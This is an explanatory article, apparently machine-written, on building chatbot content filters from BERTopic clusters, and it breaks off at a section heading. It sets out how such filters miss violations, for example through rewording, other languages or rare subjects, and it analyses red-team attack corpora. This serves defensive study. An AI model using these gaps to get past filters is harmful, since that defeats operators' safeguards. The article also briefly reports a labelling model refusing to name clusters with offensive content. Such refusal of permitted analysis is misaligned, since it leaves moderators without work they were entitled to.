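# BERTopic clusters as a content filter: how nearest-topic screening works and what it misses

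## What a topic filter is and where it is used

A topic filter is a content filter that blocks or allows a text according to its topic. A bank, for instance, might use one to block chatbot messages about cryptocurrency. One way to build a topic filter is with BERTopic, a free software package whose method Grootendorst presented in *BERTopic* (2022). BERTopic sorts a large collection of texts into groups by meaning and gives each group a list of typical keywords. The operator reviews the groups and marks some as forbidden, and the filter then blocks any new text assigned to one of them.

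### Embeddings, clusters and topics

The sorting rests on sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a language model trained for the job (an encoder) computes it so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. One small and popular encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns every text into 384 numbers. To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, software usually computes their cosine similarity:

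cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Cosine similarity is calculated by multiplying two embedding vectors number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

*Semantic Textual Similarity*, part of the manual for the widely used Sentence Transformers embedding library, gives a score of 0.67 to "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!", which share no content words. "He drove to the stadium" scores 0.10 against one and 0.14 against the other. A keyword list containing "weather" would catch only the first sentence about the weather, while a filter that compares embeddings has a fair chance of catching both. Wording still affects the scores. In the same manual, "The new movie is awesome" and "The new movie is so great",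 which share most of their words, score 0.89.

A cluster is a group of texts whose embeddings lie close together, and the average of those embeddings is the cluster's centroid, or prototype. A topic model is software that finds the subjects in a collection of texts. Older topic models, such as latent Dirichlet allocation, use word counts and ignore how words relate in meaning. BERTopic clusters embeddings, then picks out the words that mark each cluster. A topic is a cluster together with its keywords or label. Texts that fit no cluster go into an outlier group, which BERTopic numbers -1.

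The basic BERTopic procedure derives clusters from the content of the documents, without a preset list of topics, so there is no reason to expect the clusters' boundaries to match those of a content policy.

### A topic is not a violation

The topic of a text is what the text is about. A content policy usually forbids doing something, seeking help with it, or enabling somebody else to do it, rather than writing about it. A violation is a text that breaks the written policy, whatever its topic.

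Suppose a health chatbot's policy forbids helping people get opioids without a prescription, and the operator has blocked a cluster with the keywords "oxycodone, opioid, painkiller, dose". The question "Where can I buy oxycodone without a prescription?" violates the policy and would probably be assigned to that cluster. So would "My father came home from surgery with oxycodone, can he take it with his blood pressure pills?", which breaks no rule. "What should I tell the dentist hurts, so that I get the strong stuff?" violates the policy but may well be assigned to a cluster about teeth. Adjusting the threshold, the similarity at which the filter changes its decision, does not help much here. If the question about the father is closer to the blocked cluster than the dentist question is, any threshold loose enough to block the dentist question also blocks the one about the father.

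Such overlap is a known problem for guardrails, the filters that developers put around language models. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, give medical and legal discussions as examples of harmless text that a guardrail may flag because it resembles harmful text. (They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails.)

Two texts that give opposite instructions can score as nearly identical on a similarity measure. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited software checks that compare two texts by cosine similarity and act at a fixed cut-off. An instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients and an instruction to administer it scored 0.96. The check Frias examined, which was meant to detect changes of meaning in rewritten instructions, missed all 56 harmful changes. Both sentences are about giving a study drug to patients, so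 the 0.96 is a mistake in a topic filter only when the operator takes closeness in topic as a sign that two texts deserve the same decision.

The audit's test sets are small, and they compare pairs of texts rather than a text with a cluster. Embeddings do sometimes capture the difference between a reversal and a paraphrase. When Frias held the overlap in wording constant, the two best encoders separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. AUROC measures how well a score ranks one class above another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But no single cut-off worked both for pairs that shared many words and for pairs that shared few.

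### Recall, precision and the false-positive rate

Three numbers describe how well a filter does, and all of them count violations, not topics.

- Recall is the share of all violations that the filter blocks.
- Precision is the share of blocked texts that are violations.
- The false-positive rate is the share of permitted texts that the filter blocks.

For example, a filter might screen 10,000 messages, 100 of which are violations, and block 150 messages, 60 of which are violations. Its recall is 60 in 100, or 60%. Its precision is 60 in 150, or 40%. Its false-positive rate is 90 in 9,900, or 0.9%. When violations are rare, a filter can have a low false-positive rate even though most of the messages it blocks are not violations, so an operator needs to know both its precision and its false-positive rate. A vendor or paper that reports only one of them gives the operator too little information.

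### Three uses

The most obvious use of a topic filter is to block forbidden topics. The operator lists those topics, and any text that matches none of them passes, including new kinds of violation that aren't on the list.

A filter can instead admit only permitted topics. Kong's *Only allow messages about a specific topic* configures a workplace IT assistant with a list of subjects such as network troubleshooting and system administration, and blocks any message that matches none of them. This suits services with a narrow task. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, give the example of a healthcare policy chatbot that writes Python code when asked. They also point out that "off-topic" means little for an assistant that may chat about anything. A message that breaks the rules can still pass if it matches a permitted topic. The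 IT assistant's list includes cybersecurity, for example, and a request for help breaking into a computer system would probably match that topic too.

The remaining use is removing material from training data. The filter runs over a stored collection before anyone trains a model on it. Slower checks are practical because nobody is waiting for an answer. However, wrongly removed texts can go unnoticed for a long time because no one complains about them.

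*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses a language model rather than clusters to sort text by subject, and two of its prompts show the kinds of rules such sorting can involve. One tells the model to pick out texts about Harry Potter but not general material on wizards and potions, though a cluster of fantasy writing might easily include both. The other, for biological and cyber risks, mixes a rule about topics with a rule about violations. It lists virology and genetics alongside bioweapons, but it also tells the model to focus on content that could enable harm and to classify doubtful cases as harmful.

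### Topic rules in current products

Several companies offer topic rules for chatbots. The products look alike from the outside, but the machinery differs a good deal.

The tools most similar to a BERTopic filter are gateways, programs that sit between users and a language model. Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy* compares the embedding of each request with the embeddings of phrases on an allow list and a deny list. If a request matches both, the deny list takes precedence. By default, the policy checks only the user's latest message. Kong warns that the same request can score differently in another language and get past the threshold, and advises operators to add other controls. Cloud APIM's *Semantic contains* works on the same principle.

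One entry in Kong's *Only deny messages about a specific topic* reads "Hacking techniques or penetration testing without authorization". The policy depends on the last two words, but an embedding comparison can do very little with them because a tester with a signed contract and an intruder may type the same request.

Other vendors make the decision with a model that takes both the text and the rule as input. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* uses a zero-shot classifier, which scores a text against a description without having seen training examples for it. Cloudflare tells customers to describe what the user is trying to do as well as the subject, which moves the product some way from detecting topics towards detecting violations.

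NVIDIA's toolkit NeMo Guardrails has filtered topics in more than one way. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the original design, in which the developer writes sample messages for each kind of request. The toolkit uses embeddings to find the samples most similar to a new message and puts them into a prompt, and a language model classifies the request. An option described in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* skips the language model and uses the closest sample. In the newer method, described in NVIDIA's *Topic Control*, the operator writes rules in plain English instead of samples, and a specially tuned language model outputs "on-topic" or "off-topic". Rebedea and colleagues advised against relying on their toolkit alone, above all for safety.

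AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* explains in detail how to write a denied topic for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running language models, but doesn't explain what compares the topic with the text. It tells customers to use word filters instead of denied topics to catch names or single words.

| Product | What the operator writes | What decides on a match |
|---|---|---|
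| Kong Semantic Prompt Guard | Phrases to allow or deny | Embedding comparison |
| Cloud APIM Semantic contains | Reference texts | Embedding comparison |
| NeMo Guardrails, topical rails | Sample messages and dialogue rules | Embedding lookup, then a language model (optional: embeddings only) |
| NVIDIA Topic Control | Rules in plain English | Language model |
| Cloudflare custom topics | Up to 20 topics, each described in at most 50 characters | Zero-shot classifier |
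| AWS denied topics | Up to 30 topics, each with a definition and up to five sample phrases | Not disclosed |

In all six, the operator comes up with the topics. A BERTopic filter takes its topics from a collection of real texts, so it can turn up subjects the operator would not have thought of, but the operator has to accept the topic boundaries that the clustering produces.

### The evidence so far

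As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of BERTopic as a blocking filter, so there are no published figures for its recall, precision or false-positive rate in that role. The available evidence comes from related work.

Grootendorst tested BERTopic on news texts and tweets for speed, topic diversity (how few keywords the topics share) and topic coherence (how strongly a topic's keywords go together). On a standard set of newsgroup posts, it scored 0.166 for coherence, on a scale from -1 to 1, against 0.058 for latent Dirichlet allocation. Diversity and coherence measure the quality of keyword lists, but a filter depends on which cluster each text is assigned to. A cluster with highly coherent keywords can still contain both permitted and forbidden texts.

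Researchers have also used BERTopic to analyse safety data. *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic* (Prakash, 2026) clusters 500 conversations from ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot exchanges labelled for toxicity and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules). It then ranks the clusters by how much toxic and jailbreak material they hold, so that people know which to review first. It does not block any texts or report precision or recall. A cluster that is 40% toxic is worth reviewing, but blocking it would stop more harmless texts than toxic ones.

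*Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026), a study of gender discrimination, likewise applies BERTopic to the output of 15 models without filtering any of it. *The Tone of Awareness* (2026), a study of mental health content on TikTok, uses BERTopic to identify subjects and a separate classifier to measure toxicity. Separating these tasks makes sense, but a pure topic filter has no separate measure of toxicity.

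Error rates are available only for other filters that compare embeddings. Chua and colleagues tested several ways of spotting off-topic requests on 17,201 examples written by GPT-4o. One method applied a threshold to the cosine similarity between the user's request and the developer's description of the chatbot's task. Its precision was 0.97 but its recall was only 0.42, so it missed more than half of the off-topic requests. Comparing each request with six stored examples worked better, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.63. GPT-4o with only an instruction to refuse off-topic questions had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.97.

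The recall of 0.42 is partly due to the threshold. The cosine scores had an AUROC of 0.89, so they ranked the requests fairly well, and a looser threshold would have caught more off-topic requests with somewhat lower precision. The precision of 0.97 depends on the share of requests that are off-topic. Chua and colleagues built their dataset with equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic requests. If the test portion had the same balance, the false-positive rate was about 1.3%, and the same filter would have a precision of roughly 0.63 in traffic where only one request in twenty is off-topic.

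*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests a detector built on prototypes, a design closer to clusters. Across four benchmarks, the detector needed 66 to 75% fewer labelled examples than an ordinary classifier on the same encoder, which would help an operator with little labelled data. But the prototypes come from examples already labelled as harmful or benign, whereas BERTopic forms its clusters without labels, so the result only partly applies to BERTopic.

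## Fitting the topic model

Before a topic filter can block anything, the operator has to fit the topic model by running BERTopic on a stored collection of texts (the corpus) to find clusters. BERTopic embeds the texts, compresses the embeddings, groups them into clusters, and then picks keywords for each cluster. The keywords therefore describe the clusters but don't affect which texts go into them.

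### Choosing the corpus

BERTopic finds a cluster only where the corpus contains enough similar texts. An operator can fit it on ordinary traffic (the messages users send), on a collection of known attacks, or on a mixture, and the clusters will differ greatly.

Violations are rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose 100 of 100,000 stored messages are requests for bomb-making instructions, and the operator has set the minimum cluster size to 150. Those 100 messages are too few to form their own cluster, so they go into the outlier group or into a larger cluster about chemistry or video games.

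Bombs are an easy subject to find in a collection of attacks. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) fitted BERTopic to 38,961 red-team records, conversations in which people were paid to try to make a chatbot misbehave. One cluster, with 838 records, was about bombs.

A collection of attacks contains few or no permitted texts, so its clusters separate kinds of attack from each other rather than attacks from ordinary messages. One cluster in the red-team corpus has "train dog", "barking" and "puppy" among its keywords, and Harandizadeh and colleagues filed it under animal abuse. In ordinary traffic, those words would probably come from pet owners asking for advice. A filter fitted only on attacks has no cluster for such questions, so one about a barking puppy may well be assigned to the animal abuse cluster.

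Even texts written in response to the same prompts can produce different clusters. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* fitted BERTopic separately to 45 sets of 10,000 completions, one for each combination of model and group (women, men or people in general). GPT-5's completions about men included a cluster of 1,997 texts about breast cancer, but its completions about women, from the same prompts, included no such cluster. Fitting BERTopic to each model's whole output produced 15 clusters with "rape" or "raped" among the top words, all from GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. A filter fitted on GPT-4's output would therefore have had no rape cluster to block.

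Fitting the model on a mixture of customer traffic and attacks lets forbidden clusters form alongside permitted ones. But people hired to write attacks don't write like customers, so a cluster may form around the style of one source instead of a subject. The operator can detect this by recording where each text came from and counting the sources in each cluster.

The operator also has to decide what counts as one text. BERTopic assigns each text to a single topic, which Grootendorst lists as a weakness, since real documents often cover several. One remedy is to split them. In *Beyond the Rabbit Hole*, Doan, Russo and De Francisci Morales (2026) split 12,747 posts from an online support group for people whose relatives believe in conspiracy theories into about 364,000 sentences before clustering. Splitting can expose one forbidden sentence in a long harmless message, but a sentence like "How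 much would I need?" is hard to interpret without the sentences around it. The live filter should screen the same unit of text that was used to fit the model.

### Embedding the texts

BERTopic's default encoder for English is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small model described in the previous section. A service with users in several countries needs a multilingual encoder, and BERTopic has one that covers more than 50 languages, according to its *Hyperparameter Tuning*. The live filter must use the same encoder as the fitted model, because embeddings from different encoders aren't comparable. Changing the encoder later means fitting and reviewing the clusters again.

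The encoder determines which texts count as similar, and no later setting can restore a distinction it has lost. In *TriTopic*, Egger (2026) calls this loss "embedding blur". In Egger's example, one hotel review praises the breakfast buffet and another praises the dinner and wine, but both end up in a general food cluster, which doesn't help a hotel that wants to know about breakfast. A filter might likewise lose the difference between storing a rifle safely and hiding one from the police. Egger proposes combining the embeddings with a comparison of the exact words, but Egger is promoting a rival to BERTopic, and the hotel reviews are only an illustration. An operator can test for blur by embedding a few dozen pairs of permitted and forbidden messages on the same subject and checking each pair's similarity score.

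BERTopic's *tips and tricks* advises against deleting stop words (very common words such as "the" and "not") before embedding, because the encoder needs the whole sentence. Older text-mining guides often recommend deleting them before analysis, but with a typical stop-word list, "I do not want to hurt him" becomes "want hurt". Deleting them later, when BERTopic picks the keywords, is safe.

### Reducing the dimensions

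An embedding from the default encoder is a list of 384 numbers, or dimensions. Grootendorst notes that as the number of dimensions grows, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest, so distance becomes less useful for telling which points are close together. BERTopic therefore uses an algorithm called UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) to reduce each embedding to five numbers by default.

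UMAP first finds each text's nearest neighbours in the original space and links them in a network, with stronger links for closer neighbours. It then gives every text a position in the smaller space and gradually adjusts the positions, pulling linked texts together and pushing others apart. This largely preserves neighbourhoods but not exact distances, so a cosine similarity of 0.7 between two original embeddings does not correspond to any particular distance after the reduction.

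The most important setting here is `n_neighbors`, the number of neighbours UMAP links each text to, which is 15 by default. Higher values give a broader view of the corpus and often produce larger clusters, which can weaken a filter when a forbidden subject is rare. If only 20 texts in the corpus concern nerve agents and UMAP links each of them to 50 neighbours, most of those neighbours must be about something else, and the links pull the 20 texts towards the bigger subjects around them.

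The number of dimensions to keep, `n_components`, has a less direct effect. Too few dimensions leave too little information to form proper clusters, and with too many the clustering algorithm works poorly.

### Finding the clusters

The clustering algorithm is HDBSCAN, which looks for crowded regions separated by emptier ones. The better-known k-means algorithm needs to be told the number of clusters in advance and puts every text into one of them. HDBSCAN works out the number from the data and can leave a text unassigned. It works in four steps:

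1. For each text, it measures the distance to the *n*th nearest neighbour, where *n* is a setting called `min_samples`. This core distance is short in crowded regions and long in sparse ones.
2. It redefines the distance between two texts as the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and their two core distances. This pushes isolated texts further away from everything else.
3. It joins all the texts into one tree using the shortest possible links, then removes the links from longest to shortest, so that the corpus falls apart into smaller and smaller pieces. A piece counts as a cluster only if it has at least `min_cluster_size` texts.
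4. It keeps the clusters that hold together over the widest range of distances. Texts outside them form the outlier group.

The minimum cluster size is the number of texts a subject needs to have its own cluster. The default is 10, and BERTopic's guide suggests 100 or even 500 for a corpus of nearly a million texts. Doan and colleagues raised it step by step until their topics overlapped less, and settled on 50. They got 461 topics and judged only 198 relevant to their research. The rest included trivial details of daily life and conversational filler.

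A low minimum cluster size can let rare forbidden subjects form their own clusters, but it may leave the operator with hundreds of clusters to review. Raising it makes the review quicker but can put questions about gun licences and questions about untraceable guns into one cluster, so the operator has to block both or allow both.

BERTopic's `nr_topics` setting can also reduce the number of topics after clustering. Grootendorst describes it as repeatedly merging the least common topic with the topic whose keywords are most similar. This is risky for a filter fitted on ordinary traffic, because the forbidden subjects are likely to be among the smallest clusters and so among the first to be merged into permitted ones.

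By default, `min_samples` equals the minimum cluster size, and setting it lower reduces the number of outliers. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (Compton, 2025) compared 1,140 BERTopic runs and concluded that changing the settings to shrink the outlier group mainly makes the largest topics bigger. If lowering `min_samples` has this effect and one of those topics is blocked, the filter will probably block more permitted text.

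The evidence for that conclusion is shaky. The correlation between the size of the outlier group and Compton's measure of imbalance was 0.57 in one corpus and -0.55 in the other. The formula printed for imbalance (one minus the sum of the squared topic shares) also rises as topics become more equal in size, when it should fall. The runs are better evidence of how much results can vary. In 301 runs on the larger corpus, the outlier group ranged from 41,846 to 62,180 sentences.

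| Setting | Default | What it does to a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Determines which texts count as similar |
| `n_neighbors` (UMAP) | 15 | Higher values favour large clusters over rare subjects |
| `n_components` (UMAP) | 5 | Too few lose information, too many hinder clustering |
| `min_cluster_size` (HDBSCAN) | 10 | Sets the smallest subject that can have its own cluster |
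| `min_samples` (HDBSCAN) | Same as `min_cluster_size` | Lower values leave fewer outliers |
| Random seed (UMAP) | Not set | A fixed seed makes a run repeatable |

An operator who supplies a customised HDBSCAN model should also set `prediction_data=True`, because otherwise the model can't assign new texts to its clusters for screening.

### Extracting the keywords

BERTopic now has clusters but no description of them. It gets one from class-based TF-IDF, a formula that gives a word a high score if the word is frequent in one cluster and uncommon elsewhere. Grootendorst adapted it from TF-IDF (term frequency-inverse document frequency), an old method for finding the words that characterise a document. BERTopic joins all the texts in a cluster into one long document and scores each word *t* in cluster *c*:

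W(*t*,*c*) = tf(*t*,*c*) × log(1 + *A* / tf(*t*))

Here tf(*t*,*c*) is the number of times the word *t* appears in cluster *c*, tf(*t*) is the number of times it appears across all clusters, and *A* is the average number of words per cluster. The logarithm is natural.

In a corpus where *A* is 10,000, a cluster about guns might contain "rifle" 40 times, out of 50 times overall. "Rifle" then scores 40 × log(1 + 10,000/50) = 40 × 5.30, or about 212. If "how" appears 200 times in the cluster but 8,000 times overall, it scores 200 × log(1 + 10,000/8,000) = 200 × 0.81, or about 162. "Rifle" ranks higher although "how" is five times as frequent in the cluster.

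The current library also divides each count by the total number of words in the cluster before applying the weight, as the source code in BERTopic's *c-TF-IDF* shows. If the gun cluster has 10,000 words, "rifle" scores 0.0212 and "how" scores 0.0162. The order of words within a cluster stays the same, because every count is divided by the same number, but scores become easier to compare across clusters. Forty mentions of "rifle" count for ten times as much in a cluster of 10,000 words as in one of 100,000.

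"How" still ranks high on the list, with a score of 162 to 212 for "rifle". BERTopic's manual describes two optional ways to push common words down. One takes the square root of the normalised counts, which raises the ratio of the score for "rifle" to the score for "how" from 1.3 to 2.9. The other replaces the logarithm with a weighting from the search-engine formula BM25. In the example, with unnormalised counts, this leaves "rifle" at about 212 but cuts "how" to about 45.

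The operator can also supply seed words, such as "bomb", whose weights the library doubles by default. This makes the words more prominent in the keyword lists but does not change which cluster any text belongs to.

Keywords also depend on the rest of the corpus. If "rifle" appeared 2,000 times overall, because many other clusters discussed weapons, its score in the gun cluster would fall from 212 to about 72, well below "how". A cluster of the same gun texts may therefore have quite different keywords in an attack corpus than in ordinary traffic. An operator who reads the keywords, or a language model that writes labels from them, may then describe the same cluster differently.

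### BERTopic on 38,961 attacks

The red-team study is a fairly complete example of the process on safety data. Harandizadeh and colleagues used BERTopic to sort attacks, not to block them, because they wanted to know which kinds of harm a model trained to score harmlessness rates as most serious. The records came from a public Anthropic dataset. Each was a whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and usually had one to four turns.

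BERTopic was run with the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, a larger model from the same family as the default, with 15 neighbours, five dimensions and a minimum cluster size of 150. It found 38 topics. The largest, about racism, had 3,484 records, followed by theft with 3,135 and sex with 2,877. The smallest, about stabbing, had 152, so a minimum of 155 would have ruled it out as a separate cluster.

Because the model was fitted on whole conversations, the speaker labels "human" and "assistant" appear throughout the keyword lists, in entries such as "human steal" and "car assistant". The violence cluster includes "hotline 800", which probably comes from the chatbot's replies. One topic, containing 2,463 records, had keywords like "help human" and "assistant sorry", and the researchers could not match it to any of the dataset's tags. An operator who plans to screen only users' messages should fit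 the model on those alone.

To connect topics with harms, the researchers matched each topic by hand to a tag describing a type of attack. They then matched the tags to categories in Do-Not-Answer, a set of prompts that a responsible chatbot should decline. For example, they matched the topic whose keywords included "drugs" and "cocaine" to the tag "making & smuggling drugs", then to "illegal drugs and substances", and finally to "malicious uses", one of five broad categories.

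The researchers compared the mapping with human judgement on the 742 records, about 1.9%, that crowdworkers had tagged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Agreement was good for malicious uses, information hazards, and discrimination and hateful content. It was poor for misinformation and for harms from users' relationships with chatbots, and the researchers dropped both categories. The poor result for misinformation is unsurprising because a false claim can be about vaccines, a president or a company, which leaves BERTopic no single subject to find.

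The good result for information hazards applies to only part of that category. Do-Not-Answer uses the category for private and safety-critical information, but all 1,713 records assigned to it came from one topic, about home addresses and phone numbers. And since every record in the corpus was an attempted attack, kappa could only measure whether the topics sorted attacks into the right categories, not whether they would separate attacks from permitted messages.

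BERTopic left 11,365 records, or 29%, in the outlier group. By the paper's figures, attacks succeeded almost as often among these outliers (22.5%) as among the records with a topic (23.1%). A filter that blocked all 38 clusters would have no cluster for more than a quarter of the attacks it was fitted on, which would hurt its recall.

### Why coherence scores don't help

Grootendorst's 2022 coherence scores are now mainly of historical interest. The tests covered newsgroup posts, BBC news articles and Donald Trump's tweets, and each score was an average over 15 runs. BERTopic had the highest coherence on the tweets, at 0.066. Top2Vec, an earlier method that also clusters embeddings, scored higher than BERTopic on the news articles (0.171 against 0.167) and the newsgroup posts (0.192 against 0.166).

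The coherence measure in these tests is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two keywords *x* and *y*, where P is the share of texts that contain a word or a pair of words, it is:

NPMI(*x*,*y*) = log[P(*x*,*y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))] / -log P(*x*,*y*)

If "rifle" and "ammunition" each appear in 1% of texts, and 0.5% of texts contain both, the pair scores 0.74. A topic's coherence is the average score across pairs of its top words. If an operator moved every violation out of the gun cluster and the keywords stayed the same, the coherence score would not change.

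In Egger's benchmark, the method with the most coherent keywords matched the true categories less well than BERTopic did. The test used a sample of 2,000 texts from AG News, a set of news stories in four labelled categories. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), an older technique based on word counts, had the highest coherence of four methods, at 0.333, compared with 0.151 for BERTopic. But when Egger measured how well the topics matched the true categories, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect match), BERTopic scored 0.384 and NMF only 0.191. BERTopic would have been the better starting point for a filter on this corpus, although news categories are subjects and not policy rules.

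In Grootendorst's tests, the default encoder's topic coherence scores were within 0.007 of the larger all-mpnet-base-v2's on all three corpora. That is a reasonable argument for using the smaller encoder to summarise a corpus, but it doesn't show which encoder better separates permitted messages from forbidden ones. Grootendorst calls the scores only an indication and cites research that questions whether coherence matches human judgement for newer topic models.

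### Stability across reruns

Fitting BERTopic twice on the same corpus with the same settings may produce different clusters. According to its documentation, UMAP uses randomness to save time and to solve hard optimisation problems, so results can vary between runs, though usually not by much. HDBSCAN makes no random choices, so it finds the same clusters if UMAP gives it the same positions, although Compton and Egger list it as another source of variation. The random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices, therefore belongs in the UMAP settings.

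The usual measure of stability is the adjusted Rand index. It counts the pairs of texts that are in the same cluster in both runs or in different clusters in both runs, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated groupings score about 0.

Doan and colleagues ran three methods three times each on their 12,747 posts. BERTopic was by far the most stable, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.87, against 0.53 for a method that asks a language model for topics and 0.14 for latent Dirichlet allocation. But the test used whole posts and 50 topics, while the model they later used had 461 topics built from sentences, and smaller clusters may be less stable.

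Egger gives a lower figure, about 0.72, for standard implementations of this kind of clustering. Egger's own method is designed to be more stable, which creates some incentive to make the problem look large. Still, the two figures come from different conditions, and it would be unwise to expect 0.87 on every corpus.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) tested another kind of stability by comparing topics fitted on raw and cleaned versions of short survey answers. The topics overlapped by 86.7%. This figure comes from a single random seed and measures shared keywords, so it is weak evidence of whether individual texts stay in the same cluster.

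A filter can fail after a second run even when the adjusted Rand index between the two runs is very high. For example, the first run might sort 10,000 texts into 100 clusters of 100, only one of which is blocked. In the second run, the blocked cluster's texts scatter evenly among the other 99 clusters, which otherwise stay the same. The index is still about 0.98, but the operator no longer has a cluster to block.

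A fixed seed gives the operator the same clusters when repeating a run on the same data with the same software. It does not make the clusters more trustworthy, since a cluster that appears with seed 42 may be missing with seed 43. A better check is to fit the model with about ten different seeds and use a calculation from Egger's method to find, for each pair of known violations, the share of runs that put both in the same cluster. If known requests for bomb instructions stay together in nearly every run, the cluster reflects a real pattern in the corpus. If they stay together in only half the runs, the operator should change the settings or add more examples before relying on that cluster to block content.

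## Naming the clusters and deciding which to block

A fitted BERTopic model gives the operator a set of numbered clusters. Somebody then has to work out what each one is about and decide whether to block it. Names are useful for finding clusters that need checking, but names alone are a poor basis for blocking, because they describe a cluster's subject without indicating how many of its texts break the policy.

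### How a cluster gets its name

By default, BERTopic names each topic with its number and top keywords, which come from class-based TF-IDF. BERTopic's *Topic Reduction* gives the example "1_space_launch_moon_nasa". Such names are quick to scan but often ambiguous. "Rifle, barrel, ammunition" would fit a cluster of either hunters' questions or requests for untraceable guns.

Reading a few texts helps, and BERTopic can pick out representative ones. According to BERTopic's *Representations*, the library draws up to 500 texts at random from a cluster and keeps those with the most typical vocabulary, meaning their word scores are closest to the whole cluster's. An optional diversity setting makes the selection more varied.

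A language model can also write the label. BERTopic prompts the model for a short topic name, using the keywords and, by default, four representative texts. The new label replaces the keywords in the topic's description, so the operator should save the keywords first.

If 15% of a cluster's texts are violations, a random sample of four will include none 52% of the time, and if 5% are, 81% of the time. Representative texts may be even less likely than random ones to include a violation, because people trying to get round a filter often use unusual wording.

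*Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (Murray, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether written labels identify clusters better than keyword lists do. Annotators saw the main papers and journals in a cluster and picked its label from four options. The test covered 50 clusters in each of four fields.

| Field | Correct with keywords | Correct with written labels |
|---|---|---|
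| Plant biology | 70% | 78% |
| Oncology | 90% | 82% |
| Artificial intelligence | 92% | 90% |
| Psychology | 94% | 82% |

The written labels were quicker to use but not more accurate overall. With keywords, annotators often just looked for a word that also appeared in a paper's title. The test was also fairly easy, since the three wrong labels came from randomly chosen clusters in the same field. An operator may have a harder task, such as telling a cluster about chemistry homework from a neighbouring one about explosives.

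Murray and colleagues also found that labels were vague more often when they were written only from the titles of highly cited papers, because those papers were often untypical of their clusters. Naming a cluster of chatbot messages from the ones users reported most could cause the same problem. The labelling model should get the cluster's keywords as well as the texts.

The labelling model sometimes returns no name for a cluster. In *LLM-Assisted Topic Reduction for BERTopic on Social Media Data*, Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2025) gave four language models BERTopic topics from three collections of tweets, one of which consisted of cyberbullying. Llama-3-8B often failed to respond when the material included racism, antisemitism or sexual violence, particularly when it was given written labels instead of keywords. They attribute this to training that discourages models from repeating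 harmful content. They don't report how often it happened, and newer models may behave differently. But the clusters most likely to trigger a refusal are the ones a content filter depends on most, so a person should review every unnamed cluster.

### How well names match the texts

The most relevant check of cluster names on moderation data comes from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) clustered posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled in 2025, fitting a separate model for each label, such as "threat" or "self-harm". They used UMAP and HDBSCAN, which BERTopic uses by default, but not BERTopic itself, and they embedded images and video as well as text.

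Their naming method sampled up to about 385 posts per cluster. A language model summarised the posts in batches of 32, then combined the summaries. Next, the model received the summaries of all the clusters under one label and gave each cluster a name of two to five words that distinguished it from the others. Naming the clusters together prevents several of them from getting the same name, such as "political insults".

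Three annotators then rated the names of 31 clusters from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), after looking at up to ten posts from each cluster. The average rating was 4.58, with 92.5% of ratings at 4 or 5 and none at 1 or 2. The annotators also saw the model's summary of each cluster, which may have made them more generous.

These ratings measure whether a name fits the subject. In a separate test, Singh and colleagues had annotators judge whether individual posts were unsafe under Bluesky's policies. The annotators judged only 51% of 112 sampled posts labeled "rude" to be unsafe. An accurately named cluster of rude posts could therefore still contain about as many acceptable posts as unsafe ones. Part of the gap between the label and the judgments is due to missing context, because nearly all the "rude" posts were replies and the annotators could not see the posts being answered.

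Some of the Bluesky names would be easy to misread in a list. "Nazi/fascist slurs" might sound like Nazi propaganda, but the posts call political opponents Nazis. "Pedophilia accusations" is a cluster of insults. One cluster under "self-harm" consisted of posts sharing an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest the erasure of the history of slavery. A careful reader would notice from its name, "Slavery scars vs. Trump erasure", that it didn't belong there, but an operator who blocked everything under "self-harm" would block these posts too.

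People can also disagree about what a cluster is about. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) showed annotators 15 keywords and seven texts from a topic, asked them to name it, and then asked how well seven other texts fitted the name. One BERTopic topic from a collection of US bills had the keywords "vehicle recorder motor retrieved retrieval". Annotators' names for it ranged from "Vehicle Data Privacy and Ownership Rights" to "Vehicle Owner and Safety Legislation". A rule that blocked vehicle safety would cover quite different texts from one that blocked vehicle data.

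The second part of the test is more worrying for a filter, because on Wikipedia articles several of the eight BERTopic topics tested had a negative correlation between the model's scores and people's judgements. In those topics, the texts BERTopic scored highest tended to fit the annotators' name less well. Eight topics is a small sample, and the model used default settings, so tuning might improve the result. Still, an operator should check whether a name fits texts that weren't used to choose it.

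A language model can do some of this checking. Hoyle and colleagues found that the best models agreed with the annotators about fit roughly as well as another annotator would. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) similarly flags a cluster as incoherent when representative texts do not support its summary. Neither check tests whether the texts break a policy.

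### Large clusters and small ones

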